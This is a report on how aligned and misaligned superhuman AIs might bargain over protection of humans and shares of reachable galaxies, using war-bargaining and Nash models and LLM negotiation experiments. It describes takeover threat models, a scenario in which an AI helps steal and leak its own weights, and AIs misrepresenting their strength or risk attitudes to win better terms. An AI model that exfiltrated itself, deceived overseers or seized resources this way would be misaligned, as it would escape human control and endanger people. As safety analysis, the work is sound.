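# Bargaining between human-aligned and misaligned AIs over shares of resources

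## The situation: some AIs act for humans and others do not

Bargaining between aligned and misaligned AIs is a topic in AI safety, the study of how advanced AI systems could do harm and how people could prevent it. An aligned AI acts in the interests of humans, or of some stated group of them. A misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers did not intend and would not accept. Researchers ask what would happen if both kinds existed together and were far more capable than people, and whether the aligned AIs could secure anything for humanity by making a deal with the misaligned ones. Nobody has observed such a deal, so the evidence consists of arguments, formal models and written scenarios.

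A simple case has three AIs, each better than any person at planning, arguing and inventing. A acts for humans. M1 wants to turn as much matter as possible into computers that run calculations that interest no one else, and M2 has a different goal that is just as foreign to people. Neither M1 nor M2 is hostile to humans, but humans occupy material that both could use, and they might interfere. The outcome is multipolar because none of the three AIs can overrule the other two, unlike a unipolar outcome, in which one AI dominates.

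The three could fight. Suppose they all expect that a war would leave A in sole control with probability 40% and M1 or M2 with probability 30% each, and that it would ruin a tenth of everything worth having. A then expects 36% of the original total from fighting, and M1 and M2 expect 27% each. These figures are their disagreement points: what each party expects to get if they make no deal. An AI that cares only about its expected holdings will refuse any offer below its disagreement point. The three figures add up to 90%, so a peaceful division has a further 10% to hand out, and every party can come out ahead of war. (A's real position is worse than 36% suggests if the war would kill the people it acts for.)

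### How several AIs could come to share power

Bargaining requires more than one party to remain, and that is far from certain. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an online essay, describes a unipolar scenario in which a developer races to build the first AI that can improve itself, hoping it will improve fast enough to destroy or cripple rivals that may be only slightly behind. What happens next depends on that AI's goals. An aligned AI would have no one it needed to bargain with, while a misaligned one would leave humans with no AI acting for them.

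Whether a single AI wins outright depends largely on timing. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a model from three durations: how long the leading AI needs to prepare a crippling attack, how long the next AI needs to prepare a defence, and how far the next AI lags behind. The leader wins outright if its attack time is shorter than the lag and the defence time added together. In one of their examples, the lag averages 60 units of time, the attack 6 and the defence 3, and a single winner is almost certain. In another, the lag averages 15, the attack 30 and the defence 3, and the chance of a single winner is about 0.3%. They argue provisionally that defence probably takes longer than attack, and that the lag may also be longer than the attack time. In the model, either condition is enough to produce a single winner. The case of A, M1 and M2 therefore requires the lag and the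 defence time together to be shorter than the attack time. The model also has the leader attack as soon as it can, so it leaves out the possibility that the leader would rather make a deal.

A close race between many developers also makes a mixture of aligned and misaligned AIs more likely. If each of n developers independently has a chance p of producing an aligned AI, the chance that both kinds appear is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. One developer can never produce a mixture. At p = 10%, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use as an illustration, three developers produce one 27% of the time and ten produce one 65% of the time. With three developers, nearly all of the 27% comes from outcomes with one aligned AI and two misaligned ones. In the other 73%, all three are almost always misaligned.

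This arithmetic rests on the weak assumption that each developer's success or failure at alignment is independent of the others'. Developers learn from one another, and a flaw in a method they all use could leave every AI misaligned, however many developers there are. Differences in training, on the other hand, make a mix of aligned and misaligned AIs more likely. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario by a forecasting group, two companies let their AIs reason in a form that humans cannot read, because it is faster. A third waits until it can train such an AI without the bad behaviour it saw in earlier experiments, and it ends up with the aligned one. The scenario's lead writer concludes that a close race among several companies makes it more likely that both aligned and misaligned AIs will appear. He says the careful company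 succeeds partly because he is more hopeful about alignment than his colleagues.

Theft and escape can add more parties. An AI's trained parameters, or weights, are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run a copy. In the same scenario, a Chinese company builds its leading AI from weights that state hackers stole from an American firm. A more advanced misaligned AI then helps the hackers steal its own weights, and later leaks them across the internet. A thief who runs M1 without retraining it gets an AI with M1's goals. Theft therefore spreads existing AIs across more owners and territories without giving anyone a new chance to create an aligned one.

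### Why humans would need A to negotiate

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that a mixed population of AIs would be safer for people than a single winner. If one AI in ten is aligned, a single winner has a 10% chance of being aligned, whereas about 10% of the AIs in a large multipolar population will act as humanity's "advocates". Small states gain influence through coalitions, and humanity might do the same. The main danger they see is that long wars between AIs could cause human civilian casualties even when many of the AIs are aligned. Whether the aligned tenth makes humans any safer depends on what it can get from the other nine tenths by bargaining.

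*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, another online essay, gives a reason to doubt that people could do the bargaining themselves. It compares humans to a tribe whose land two rival colonial powers want. A clever member of the tribe offers each power help against the other. The two powers hate each other more than they hate the tribe, but they share a history, meet each other far more often than they meet him, and understand in seconds what he needs ten minutes to explain. Between his meetings with them, they negotiate over his offer many times and end up making each other better offers. By this argument, the stronger parties can reach a deal without any loyalty to each other, as long as they can go through many rounds of negotiation while the weaker party goes through one.

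Humans would also struggle to check the agreement they were entering. The AIs might settle their differences by jointly designing a new AI and giving it power over all of them. People who had not solved alignment could not tell by inspecting that AI whether it would respect their interests.

The essay assumes that no AI in the negotiation cares about humans. A does, and it can follow the negotiation at full speed, examine the other side's proposals, and speak for people who cannot do either. But humans would depend on A to tell them the terms, and would have little means of judging whether it could have got better ones. Whom A acts for also matters a great deal, since an AI that faithfully serves one company or country counts as aligned with that group and may trade away everyone else's interests.

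### Protection and a share of space

A could ask for two very different things, protection and a share. Protection is a guarantee that humans survive and keep Earth or the solar system. A share is the fraction of all reachable resources that a party controls in the long run. Almost all of those resources are around other stars.

Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, worked out how much a spacefaring civilisation starting from Earth could ever affect. Space is expanding and the expansion is speeding up, so even a signal at the speed of light can reach only galaxies that are now within about 16.5 billion light years. That region holds roughly 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. *A Map of the Universe*, an astronomy paper, has a figure near the low end of that range, about 2 × 10²¹ stars that radio signals from Earth will ever pass. Ord also compares the power available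 as starlight at each scale:

| Region | Power in watts | Fraction of the reachable total |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight that falls on Earth | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| The Sun | 4 × 10²⁶ | 10⁻²⁰ |
| The Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Everything reachable | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | 1 |

M1 and M2 could leave the whole solar system to humans and give up only one part in a hundred billion billion of all resources. Leaving A a third of everything would mean giving up billions of galaxies that they could otherwise hold.

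The exact numbers depend on assumptions. Ord uses the standard cosmological model, which could be wrong, and he sets aside aliens who might already hold some of the territory. Spacecraft that reached only a tenth of the speed of light could get to about a thousandth as much matter. The solar system would still be a tiny share of the resources within reach. Even if AIs never left the Milky Way, the Sun would supply only one part in a hundred billion of the starlight available to them.

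The long-run fraction understates M1's loss from protection at the beginning, when everything M1 owns is on or near Earth. Ord calculates that each year of delay in setting out puts about one part in five billion of the reachable universe permanently out of range. At that rate, M1 would lose as much by giving up the Sun's output forever as by leaving two milliseconds late. But if sparing Earth slowed mining and building enough to delay M1's departure by ten years, M1 would lose about two billionths of the reachable universe. That is still very little, but it is some 200 billion times the loss from giving up the sunlight. M1's losses from protection come mostly from delay and from the risk that humans cause trouble later.

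People will also disagree about which demand matters more. Someone who mainly wants humanity to survive and live well gets nearly all of that from protection. Someone who thinks the value of the future grows with the number of good lives in it will regard a safe solar system as almost nothing next to a third of the galaxies. A's instructions therefore have to specify which view it serves. Even if protection takes few resources to grant, it could be hard to keep. Humans with 10⁻²⁰ of the resources could not enforce anything by themselves, so their safety would depend on whatever made M1 and M2 keep their word.

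### Deals between AIs, deals with humans, and gifts

This report covers deals like the one in the case so far, which AIs make with one another about humans. A has power of its own, and M1 and M2 concede something because they would lose more by fighting A. Two other arrangements resemble this one but work differently.

People could make a deal with an AI directly. Most proposals for such deals concern an earlier period, when a misaligned AI is strong enough to be dangerous but too weak to be sure of winning. In the main example in Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, a developer asks such an AI to help make later AIs safe and offers, in return, to donate to a foundation that looks after the AI's interests. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to prefer, for instance, a guaranteed $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. If such an AI turned out misaligned, it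 might prefer a modest, reliable payment to a small chance of a successful rebellion.

Direct deals are the only one of the three arrangements with any experimental evidence, and that evidence is limited. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes a trial in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of the AI company Anthropic let the model Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it disliked, in the hope that it would then not deceive them. In some versions they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of the model's choice. The model took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid. But the money changed its behaviour no more than an offer to take its objections directly to Fish. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research told Transformer that AIs would have good reason to be wary of such offers, since developers have a strong incentive to trick them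 into revealing their misalignment. That obstacle arises when humans still train and test the AI they are bargaining with. Humans no longer train or test M1 and M2, and A faces them as a rival power.

If M1 has defeated everyone, including A, and leaves humans the Earth because it cares about them slightly, that is a gift rather than a deal. An AI is giving a gift if it would still hand over the resources when nobody could reward it for doing so or punish it for refusing. An observer who saw only humans living undisturbed on Earth could not tell a gift from a deal, but the difference affects how long the arrangement lasts. A gift continues while the giver's preferences stay the same, whereas a deal continues while the parties have reason to keep it.

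### Two meanings of partial success

"Partial alignment success" can mean two things that are easily confused. Suppose developers build ten equally powerful AIs and, loosely speaking, achieve a tenth of full alignment. One AI might act wholly for humans while the other nine give human interests no weight. Or all ten might give human interests a tenth of the weight in their decisions and pursue other goals with the rest.

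If one AI in ten is aligned, it represents humans fully but has limited power, so what humans get depends on bargaining. If all ten AIs instead care slightly about humans, none represents them fully, and what humans get is closer to a gift, whose size depends on how each AI weighs human interests against its other aims. The philosopher Will MacAskill made the related point, in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that a misaligned AI that takes over could have any of a wide range of goals, some of which people would consider much worse than others. The two situations can also occur together. The aligned AI, A, may face a misaligned AI, M1, that mildly prefers living humans to dead ones, in which case A would have to give up less to secure their protection.

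The case of A, M1 and M2 is a mixed partial success. A will want at least protection, and perhaps a large share. What M1 and M2 will concede depends on how strong each party is and how much it values an extra galaxy. Their concessions must also hold if one of them later grows strong enough to take them back. M1 and M2 might also prefer a deal that excludes A, or be able to extract more from A by threatening the people it acts for. If A does gain something, a further question is how humanity fares with one aligned AI out of three, compared with none or all three.

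## How power and preferences set the shares

The share A can get from M1 and M2 depends on how a fight would probably end and how much each AI values extra resources. Political scientists and economists modeled both for states and traders long before anyone applied the models to AIs. The arithmetic is easiest with two parties, so M here stands for a single misaligned AI.

### Splits that both sides prefer to a fight

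War destroys things that either side could have used, so rivals who foresee the damage have a reason to settle beforehand. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) models this with two states that dispute something they could divide in any proportion. The same model applies if the two sides are an aligned AI, A, and a misaligned AI, M, and the whole prize is worth 1. A wins a war with probability p, and the winner takes everything. Fighting destroys c of value for A and k for M, in the same units as the prize. A therefore expects p − c from war, and M expects 1 − p − k. Both do better than war under any peaceful split that gives A more than p − c and less than p + k, since M then gets more than 1 − p − k. The width of this range is c + k, the total value that fighting would destroy.

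In Fearon's illustration, two people are dividing $100. They can also fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

Fearon measures the losses from war relative to what is at stake, which here is galaxies. By Ord's figures, a war on Earth that did no lasting harm except to delay M's departure into space by ten years would deprive M of only about two billionths of the reachable universe. The bargaining range would then be extremely narrow for AIs with resource-hungry preferences, meaning that they value each further unit of resources about as much as the last. It would be wider only if war might also ruin everything or leave nobody able to expand. Even so, the Sun is a far smaller fraction of the total than M would lose by fighting.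 M would therefore do better to spare the solar system than to fight, provided that sparing it delayed M less than the war would.

The bargaining range can also disappear if either side likes to gamble. Suppose A would win a fight with probability 0.6 and M with probability 0.3, and that with probability 0.1 everything is ruined. Suppose M's project works only on an enormous scale, so that M values a share by its square, and half of all resources is worth a quarter as much to it as the whole. M will then refuse any share below about 55%, because the square of 0.55 is about 0.3, its chance of winning a fight. A, if it values every unit equally, will refuse anything below 60%, so no split satisfies both. Fearon thinks few national leaders have had preferences like M's, with Hitler as a possible exception, but nobody knows how common they would be among AIs. A and M could still agree to a lottery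 in which A has a 65% chance of getting everything and M a 35% chance. Each would then have a better chance than in a fight, although the loser would have to accept the result.

At the other extreme, one side may be so strong that it would lose almost nothing by fighting. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's model to a conflict between humans and AIs of roughly human ability. He sets aside much stronger AIs because, he argues, strategic models of conflict don't apply to people who step on ant-hills. Without A's help, humans facing M could be in the ants' position. The most they could bargain for is whatever M would lose by getting rid of them. A can make war much more damaging to M, and most of what A could win for humans comes from that.

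### The Nash solution

Fearon's range shows which deals are possible but doesn't pick one. The usual way to pick one is the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950. It requires a utility for each party, which is a number for how good an outcome is by that party's own goals. Utilities are scaled so that each party prefers whichever gamble has the higher average utility. The solution is the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains in utility over their disagreement points.

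Nash showed that the product rule is the only one that meets four conditions. No other possible deal should make one party better off without making another worse off. Parties in identical positions should get identical results. Changing the units of a party's utility should not change the deal. And removing an option the parties would not have chosen should not change their choice.

With linear utilities, where a party's utility is simply its share, the result is easy to work out. Call A's share x and the two disagreement points a and m. The product of the gains is (x − a)(1 − x − m). It is largest when the two gains are equal, and solving x − a = 1 − x − m gives

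x = a + (1 − a − m)/2.

The surplus, 1 − a − m, is the part of the prize that a fight would waste. Each side therefore gets its disagreement point plus half the surplus. In Fearon's example, both people get $30 plus half of $40, which is $50. The rule extends to three parties by multiplying three gains. If A, M1 and M2 have disagreement points of 36%, 27% and 27%, each AI gets a third of the 10% surplus, so A gets about 39% and the other two get about 30% each.

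If a and m are A's and M's chances of outright victory, the formula can also be written x = (1 + a − m)/2, so A's share depends only on the difference between those chances. If A's chance of victory rises by one percentage point, its share rises by a full point when M's chance of victory falls by the same amount, but by only half a point when the chance of ruin falls instead. A gets 65% if it would win 60% of fights and M 30%, and it also gets 65% if it would win 35%, M 5%, and the other 60% would end in ruin. An AI that can turn its rival's victories into ruin therefore gets a larger share, which is one reason threats can benefit the side making them.

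Two hypothetical offers from online discussion of trade with misaligned AIs fit this formula. In both, the AI bargains directly with humans, but the arithmetic would be the same for A. In the first, an AI only slightly more capable than people estimates that an attempted takeover would have a 20% chance of succeeding and a further 10% chance of accidentally destroying the world. It offers to give up the attempt in return for a quarter of everything. Humans would keep control in the remaining 70% of cases, so the disagreement points are 70% for humans and 20% for the AI, and the surplus is 10%. Splitting the surplus equally gives humans 75% and the AI 25%. If the developers then reveal defences that cut the AI's chance of success to 5% but leave the chance of ruin unchanged, humans have an 85% chance of keeping control, and the same rule gives them 90%.

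In the other offer, an AI with a 99.9% chance of taking over proposes to keep 99.95% of the reachable universe and leave humans 0.05%. This divides the surplus equally if the remaining 0.1% is entirely a chance of ruin for both sides. If the 0.1% were instead a chance that humans would win, there would be no surplus, and humans could insist on the full 0.1%. Either share would give humans far more than protection, since even 0.05% is ten million galaxies by Ord's count.

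These offers were meant only as illustrations. They came with a warning against treating a party's chance of victory as its fair share, since the parties may find better arrangements than dividing space as if it were land, and may not be neutral about risk.

### What risk aversion costs

A party is risk-averse if it would accept less than the average value of a gamble to avoid the gamble. Many people would rather humanity have a tenth of the galaxies for certain than a one-in-five chance of all of them with extinction otherwise, even though the gamble yields twice as many galaxies on average. If A faithfully represents such people, it will be risk-averse in bargaining too, and M can take advantage of that.

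In the earlier example, A wins the fight with probability 0.6 and M with probability 0.3, and A gets 65% if both utilities are linear. If A's utility is instead the square root of its share, a quarter of all resources is half as good to A as having everything. The fight still has a utility of 0.6 for A, but so does a guaranteed 36%, because the square root of 0.36 is 0.6. A's lowest acceptable share therefore drops from 60% to 36%, while M's stays at 30%. The Nash solution maximises (√x − 0.6)(0.7 − x), where x is A's share. Setting the derivative to zero gives 3x − 1.2√x − 0.7 = 0, so x is about 52%. This is 13 percentage points less than with linear utilities, although A's chance of winning the fight is the same.

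The loss depends on how the two attitudes compare:

| A's utility | M's utility | A's share | M's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its share | Its share | 65% | 35% |
| Square root of its share | Its share | 52% | 48% |
| Its share | Square root of its share | 77% | 23% |
| Square root of its share | Square root of its share | 65% | 35% |

One proposal is to train AIs to be risk-averse, so that a misaligned one would take a modest payment over a rebellion with a small chance of success. This training would also weaken an AI's bargaining position. If it worked only on M, A would gain 12 points, but if it worked only on A, humans would get less.

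Whether A's loss of 13 percentage points matters depends on the people it serves. If value for someone grows with the square root of resources, that person loses little when A's share falls from 65% to 52%, and would prefer either share to a fight. Someone who thinks twice as many good lives are twice as good would see the same drop as a loss of more than two billion galaxies. That person would want A to bargain with linear utility and accept a higher risk of war if M refused.

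### What satiation does

Satiable preferences are a more extreme case. Suppose that M is completely satisfied with 1% of all resources, gains nothing from more, and has a 50% chance of winning a fight. A guaranteed 0.5% gives M half of complete satisfaction, which is as good as fighting. A can therefore keep between 99% and 99.5%, and the Nash solution gives A 99% and M 1%.

M's strength hardly affects humanity's share here. If M had a 99.9% chance of winning a fight, it would require 0.999% of all resources instead of 0.5%, and humans could still have 99%. A resource-hungry AI with the same chance of winning left humans 0.05% in the second offer above, so the difference in preferences alone changes humanity's share by a factor of almost two thousand.

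That result is fragile because it requires all of M's preferences to be satiable. Suppose 99% of M's utility comes from a goal that 1% of resources satisfies, and the other 1% grows steadily with everything M owns. If M would win half of all fights, it still accepts about 0.5% of resources. If M would win 99.9% of them, a deal must give it at least 99.9% of its maximum utility. Satisfying its main goal supplies 99%, and the remaining 0.9% has to come from the second goal, which takes 90% of all resources. Without the second goal, M would accept about 1%. A small share is therefore enough for a mostly satiable AI while it is uncertain of winning, but a deal may be impossible once it is almost sure to win.

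An AI with a modest goal might also want a lot of territory to protect what it has. Nobody has shown what preferences advanced AIs would have on this scale, so any estimate of the chance that M is satiable is a guess. A's best offer depends heavily on whether M is satiable, and M has a reason to hide this.

### Goals that fit together and goals that clash

So far A and M have wanted the same thing, so one side's gain has been the other's loss. Both can gain much more from a deal if their goals use different resources. Suppose A gets nine tenths of its possible value from planets and starlight, where living beings can flourish, and a tenth from cold gas far from any star. M runs slow calculations that work best in the cold, so it gets nine tenths of its possible value from the gas and a tenth from planets and starlight. A's chance of winning a fight is still 0.6, and M's is 0.3. If A takes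 65% of both resources and M takes 35%, they get 65% and 35% of their possible value. If A instead takes all the planets and starlight and M takes all the gas, each gets 90%, and this is the Nash solution.

The same logic applies to protecting Earth, on a much smaller scale. Humans value Earth far more than M would value its atoms, so Earth should go to humans in any deal that wastes nothing, provided that leaving it alone does not slow M down. It is less clear how far this logic applies beyond Earth. Goldstein repeats a common argument that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power and resources, which suggests that A and M would mostly compete for the same energy and matter. Elsewhere in the paper, he suggests that AIs may care little about territory and may fight mainly over information and control of the internet, though both views could be true of different AIs.

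The opposite situation arises when M wants something that A abhors. Suppose M would fill its share with minds that suffer, and A regards each galaxy M holds as cancelling out one of its own. A fight is then worth 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 to A, and so is a split of 65% to 35%. A will therefore refuse any share below 65%, while M still refuses any share below 30%, so the acceptable range for A's share shrinks from 60–70% to 65–70%. If A thinks M's galaxies are nine times as bad as its own are good, the range is 69–70%. The range keeps shrinking as A's aversion grows, but it never disappears, because at a split of 70% to 30%, M holds no more than it would on average after a fight, and A holds 10 points more.

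A and M may be able to bargain over how M uses its share as well as over its size. In the first version of this case, the Nash solution gives M 32.5% and A 67.5%. A subtracts M's 32.5% because of the suffering M causes, which leaves A with 0.35 by its own measure. If the suffering is a by-product that M could remove by making its calculations 2% less efficient, A could offer M 33.2% to remove it, and M would be just as well off. A would then keep 66.8% with nothing to subtract, nearly doubling its outcome to 0.668. This doesn't work if M wants the suffering itself.

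### Other solutions, and whose utility

Nash's conditions are reasonable, but an AI need not accept them. In 1975 the economist Ehud Kalai and the mathematician Meir Smorodinsky replaced the condition about unavailable deals with another. In their solution, each side gets the same fraction of the largest gain it could have got from a deal. The two solutions agree when A and M both have linear utilities, and both give A about 52% when it has square-root utility. They differ when the goals are compatible. In the case of starlight and cold gas, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A 91% of its possible value and M 83%, whereas the Nash solution gives each 90%. M would argue for the Nash solution and A for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, so they would also have to bargain over which one to use.

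The procedure can matter even more than the principle. Fearon shows that if one side can make a single final offer and knows everything about its rival, it takes the entire surplus. In a model from 1982 by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, the two sides take turns to make offers, delay is costly to both, and the more patient side gets more. If they are equally patient and offers come quickly, they split the whole prize about evenly. When either side can also break off the talks and fight, the fight affects the result only if one side would do better by fighting than by taking half. That side then gets what the fight was worth to it and no more. These are the possible results when humans would win 70% of the time, the AI 20%, and the rest is ruin:

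| How they settle | Humans | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Humans make a single final offer | 80% | 20% |
| Nash solution | 75% | 25% |
| Alternating offers, equal patience, either side may break off and fight | 70% | 30% |
| The AI makes a single final offer | 70% | 30% |

Fearon's range is safer to rely on, since the shares in every row fall inside it. When the surplus is small, the choice of bargaining solution changes the shares very little. When the parties are satiable or risk-averse, the range is wide, and the shares depend much more on how they settle.

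Every solution also needs utilities, and there is no agreed way to measure an AI's. A language model can take on many characters with different apparent wishes, so it may have no single set of preferences to measure. Later AIs may be more consistent. In principle, an observer could work out M's utility from the gambles it accepts, but if M knew that the results would set the terms of a deal, it could pretend to be bolder than it is. In the table of risk attitudes, a risk-averse M that passed for risk-neutral would raise its share from 23% to 35%. A could try the same and would gain 13 points by the same figures.

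### Private information about strength

Deceiving a rival about one's strength is advantageous for the same reason, and it can cause wars that nobody wants. In Fearon's $100 example, if each person is certain of winning, each values the fight at $80 and will accept nothing less, but no split of $100 gives both of them $80.

Rational parties with the same evidence should agree on the odds, so Fearon traces such disagreements to private information that one side has about its own forces or its will to fight. If the parties shared what they knew, the range of acceptable deals would reappear. They don't, because each has reasons to lie. A weak party gains by seeming strong, and a strong one may need to hide its plans for them to work.

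A numerical example shows how this leads to war even when everyone calculates perfectly. A does not know whether M is strong, with a 50% chance of winning a fight, or weak, with a 20% chance. A fight has a 10% chance of ending in ruin either way, so A would win 40% of the time against a strong M and 70% against a weak one. A can make one final offer. If it offers 50%, M always accepts and A keeps 50%. If it offers 20%, a weak M accepts and A keeps 80%, but a strong M fights and A expects only 40%. When A thinks the two types are equally likely, it expects an average of 60% from the low offer and 50% from the safe one, so it makes the low offer, and half the time there is a war. A should prefer the safe offer only if it is more than 75% sure that M is strong.

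M cannot solve this by announcing that it is strong, since a weak M would make the same announcement. Fearon argues that a signal is informative only if a weaker party would hesitate to send it, and that the signals that best meet this test, such as mobilising troops, themselves create a real risk of war. In his example, Russian leaders in 1904 were almost sure they would win a war with Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were about even. Japan knew from its intelligence service how weak Russian forces in the region were, and it also knew how good its own untested army had become. Japan would have compromised, but the Russians had no reason to believe its claims about its forces.

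*Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) shows more generally that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when the parties have different information about the balance of power, even if they can write and enforce any contract.

Goldstein thinks this problem is worse between AIs and humans than between states. AI capabilities are hard to measure, the two sides have no earlier war to learn from, humans cannot read an AI's plans from its inner workings, and the sides may weigh the same evidence differently. Some of these obstacles would be smaller between A and M, which could reason in similar ways and analyse each other far better than people can. But they would still have no earlier war to learn from, and each could have weapons that the other had not thought of.

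Superhuman AIs might also be able to share secrets in ways that states can't. They could agree to accept the result of a simulated war, or of a real one fought over a hundredth of the territory. Or each could send a copy of itself into a sealed computer, where the copies would reveal everything, agree on terms and then be erased. But the terms would give away some of what the copies knew. Under the Nash solution with linear utilities, for example, A could work out from its share exactly how far its chance of winning exceeded M's. A party with enough to hide might also refuse to send a copy. Sceptics suspect that an information gap bad enough to cause a war may also be bad enough to stop the parties from agreeing to close it.

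Fearon also considers deals that fail because the parties cannot divide what they want. His example is a throne, and control of a future joint government of AIs could be another. He thinks true cases are rare, because the side that gives way can be compensated with something else, or the two can draw lots, as Mafia families have done with construction contracts. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that indivisible stakes cannot remove the range of acceptable deals. Even for a throne, both sides would prefer a lottery to a war with the same odds, because the lottery destroys nothing. A loser who is still armed may refuse to honour the draw, so the problem is whether the parties will keep their promises. The same problem arises if M expects to grow stronger after signing.

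### Experiments with language models

Researchers have begun to let language models bargain with one another over goods and supply contracts. The models cannot use force, they pursue aims that people gave them, and none is close to A or M in ability. These trials can still test whether the more capable bargainer gets better terms.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that the company ran in December 2025 for 69 of its employees. An AI agent interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, then traded for them without consulting them again. In two of the four parallel versions of the market, Anthropic randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer. The median price was $12. People with Opus also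 completed about two more deals each. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect.

The people with the weaker agent did not notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Anthropic calls the trial a pilot with volunteers, so the effect sizes may not carry over to other markets. But if people cannot tell that an agent sold their bicycle too cheaply, they probably could not tell whether A could have got them more galaxies.

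In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran a larger experiment, with 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew the likely demand for a product bargained with a seller who did not. Among OpenAI's models, the stronger one did better, and swapping which of the two was the seller shifted the division of the gains by about 17 percentage points. This pattern did not hold between companies. Alibaba's most capable model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' models, the worst result of any top model in that role.

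Liang and Xu told each agent in its instructions how much it would lose from delay, and these figures explained 90% of the variation that their design produced in how the agents divided the gains. This result fits Rubinstein's model, in which the more patient side gets more, and suggests that the person who writes an agent's instructions can affect its share more than the person who chooses the model.

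The agents reached a deal in 98.9% of negotiations despite having private information, though it may have slowed them down. They took about three rounds on average, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25, and under the experiment's rules the delay wasted between 21% and 34% of the possible gains. The agents could not start a fight while they waited, so the result doesn't show how often A and M would start one.

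Some models fail at the more basic step of accounting for what they would get without a deal. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), another bargaining experiment, put models in strong or weak positions by varying their alternatives and time pressure.

Weak sellers still opened with extremely high prices, and models tended to concede more when their bargaining position was strong than when it was weak. Such agents don't fit Fearon's or Nash's theories of bargaining, because their disagreement point has little influence on what they accept. More capable models seem to make fewer errors of this kind. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the least capable group of models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side 19.2% of the time, the middle group 0.6%, and the most capable group never.

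## Whether an aligned AI can survive and keep its power

The calculations so far assume that A still exists when bargaining starts. If M can destroy A before A has any defences, A's disagreement point is zero and M has no reason to offer A anything. A has to survive the period when AIs first become dangerous to one another, and then keep its power while M tries to outgrow it.

### Surviving the first attack

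Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built their lag-attack-defence model for this early period. They define an attack as any action that permanently disempowers a rival that has not yet put up a defence. Each AI first goes through a "takeoff", which ends once it is pursuing its goals freely and is able to attack or defend. Suppose takeoff takes time T for both AIs, but the second starts later by some lag. The first AI can attack at T + attack time, and the second is safe from lag + T + defence time onwards. T cancels, so the outcome depends only on whether the attack time is shorter than the lag plus the defence time. To survive, the second AI must prepare its defence faster than the leader prepares its attack, by more than the lag.

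Nobody knows these durations, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model each one as a bell curve. In the example with a lag of 60, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, those figures are averages, with standard deviations of 3, 1 and 1 respectively. The margin by which lag plus defence exceeds attack averages 57. Its variance is 9 + 1 + 1 = 11, so its standard deviation is about 3.3. The second AI would survive only if the margin fell 17 standard deviations below its average. In the example with a lag of 15 and an attack time of 30, both have a standard deviation of 3, and the defence time is unchanged. The margin averages −12, with a standard deviation of about 4.4. The leader wins only if the margin is at least 2.75 standard deviations above its average, which is why the chance of a single winner is 0.3%.

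In a third illustration, closer to what many people expect of a fast race, the lag is probably months, while attack and defence take days. The orderings in which the leader is sure to win then have a total probability of at least 92%. This result depends heavily on the lag, and *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* gives three reasons to expect a short one: extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, hardware takes time to build, and the leading developers are close together.

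Scarce computing power can also save the second AI. If attack takes 100 days, defence takes 50 and the lag is 51, the second AI would be safe after 101 days, so the leader wins by one day. If both AIs have so little computing power that attack and defence take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 days, but the second AI is safe after 126. Engineers could also give A a head start by finding and fixing flaws in its systems before it starts running.

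### What the model leaves out

The model treats both AIs as equally fast, but A may be slower because its developers have taken more care. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention this "alignment tax" and suggest giving each AI its own durations. The takeoff times then no longer cancel out. Suppose M finishes its takeoff 15 days before A is due to finish and needs 20 days to attack, while A needs 3 days to defend itself. A is safe 18 days after M's takeoff ends, two days before the attack. If A's developers spend five more days testing it, A would not be safe until three days after the attack.

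M might attack as soon as it can, as the basic model assumes. If A were in the lead, it might not attack, because an attack could kill people or because it had to wait for permission. A misaligned leader could therefore end up alone in cases where an aligned leader would share power.

In a later version, each AI attacks only if it expects to gain. Suppose M values total control at 1, peaceful coexistence at 0.4 and the aftermath of a failed attack at 0.2. An attack with probability p of success is worth p + 0.2(1 − p), which is more than 0.4 when p is above 25%. If A could retaliate so heavily that a failed attack was worth 0 to M, M would need a chance above 40%. If a failed attack left M as well off as coexistence, any chance of success would be enough. If M had satiable preferences, it might value coexistence at 0.99, and with the same threat of retaliation as in the 40% case, it would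 attack only if its chance of winning was above 99%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest limiting how much an AI can value any outcome.

More rivals make a single winner less likely, since the leader has to divide its effort and beat each of them in time. If it has an independent 80% chance of eliminating each of three rivals, it has a 51% chance of eliminating all three. This helps A less than it helps the population as a whole, because A still faces an 80% chance of elimination. Uncertainty about who is ahead gives A some protection, because an AI that might be behind risks being destroyed while it prepares an attack, and so has more reason to defend itself first.

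The most important assumption for A is that the AIs cannot avoid war by bargaining. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend it by arguing that the leader would still gain by attacking after its rival had made concessions, and that the concessions would make the attack easier. They accept that large gains from trade could give the leader a reason to keep its word. If their argument is right, A cannot rely on promises for its safety and has to be hard to destroy before it can bargain.

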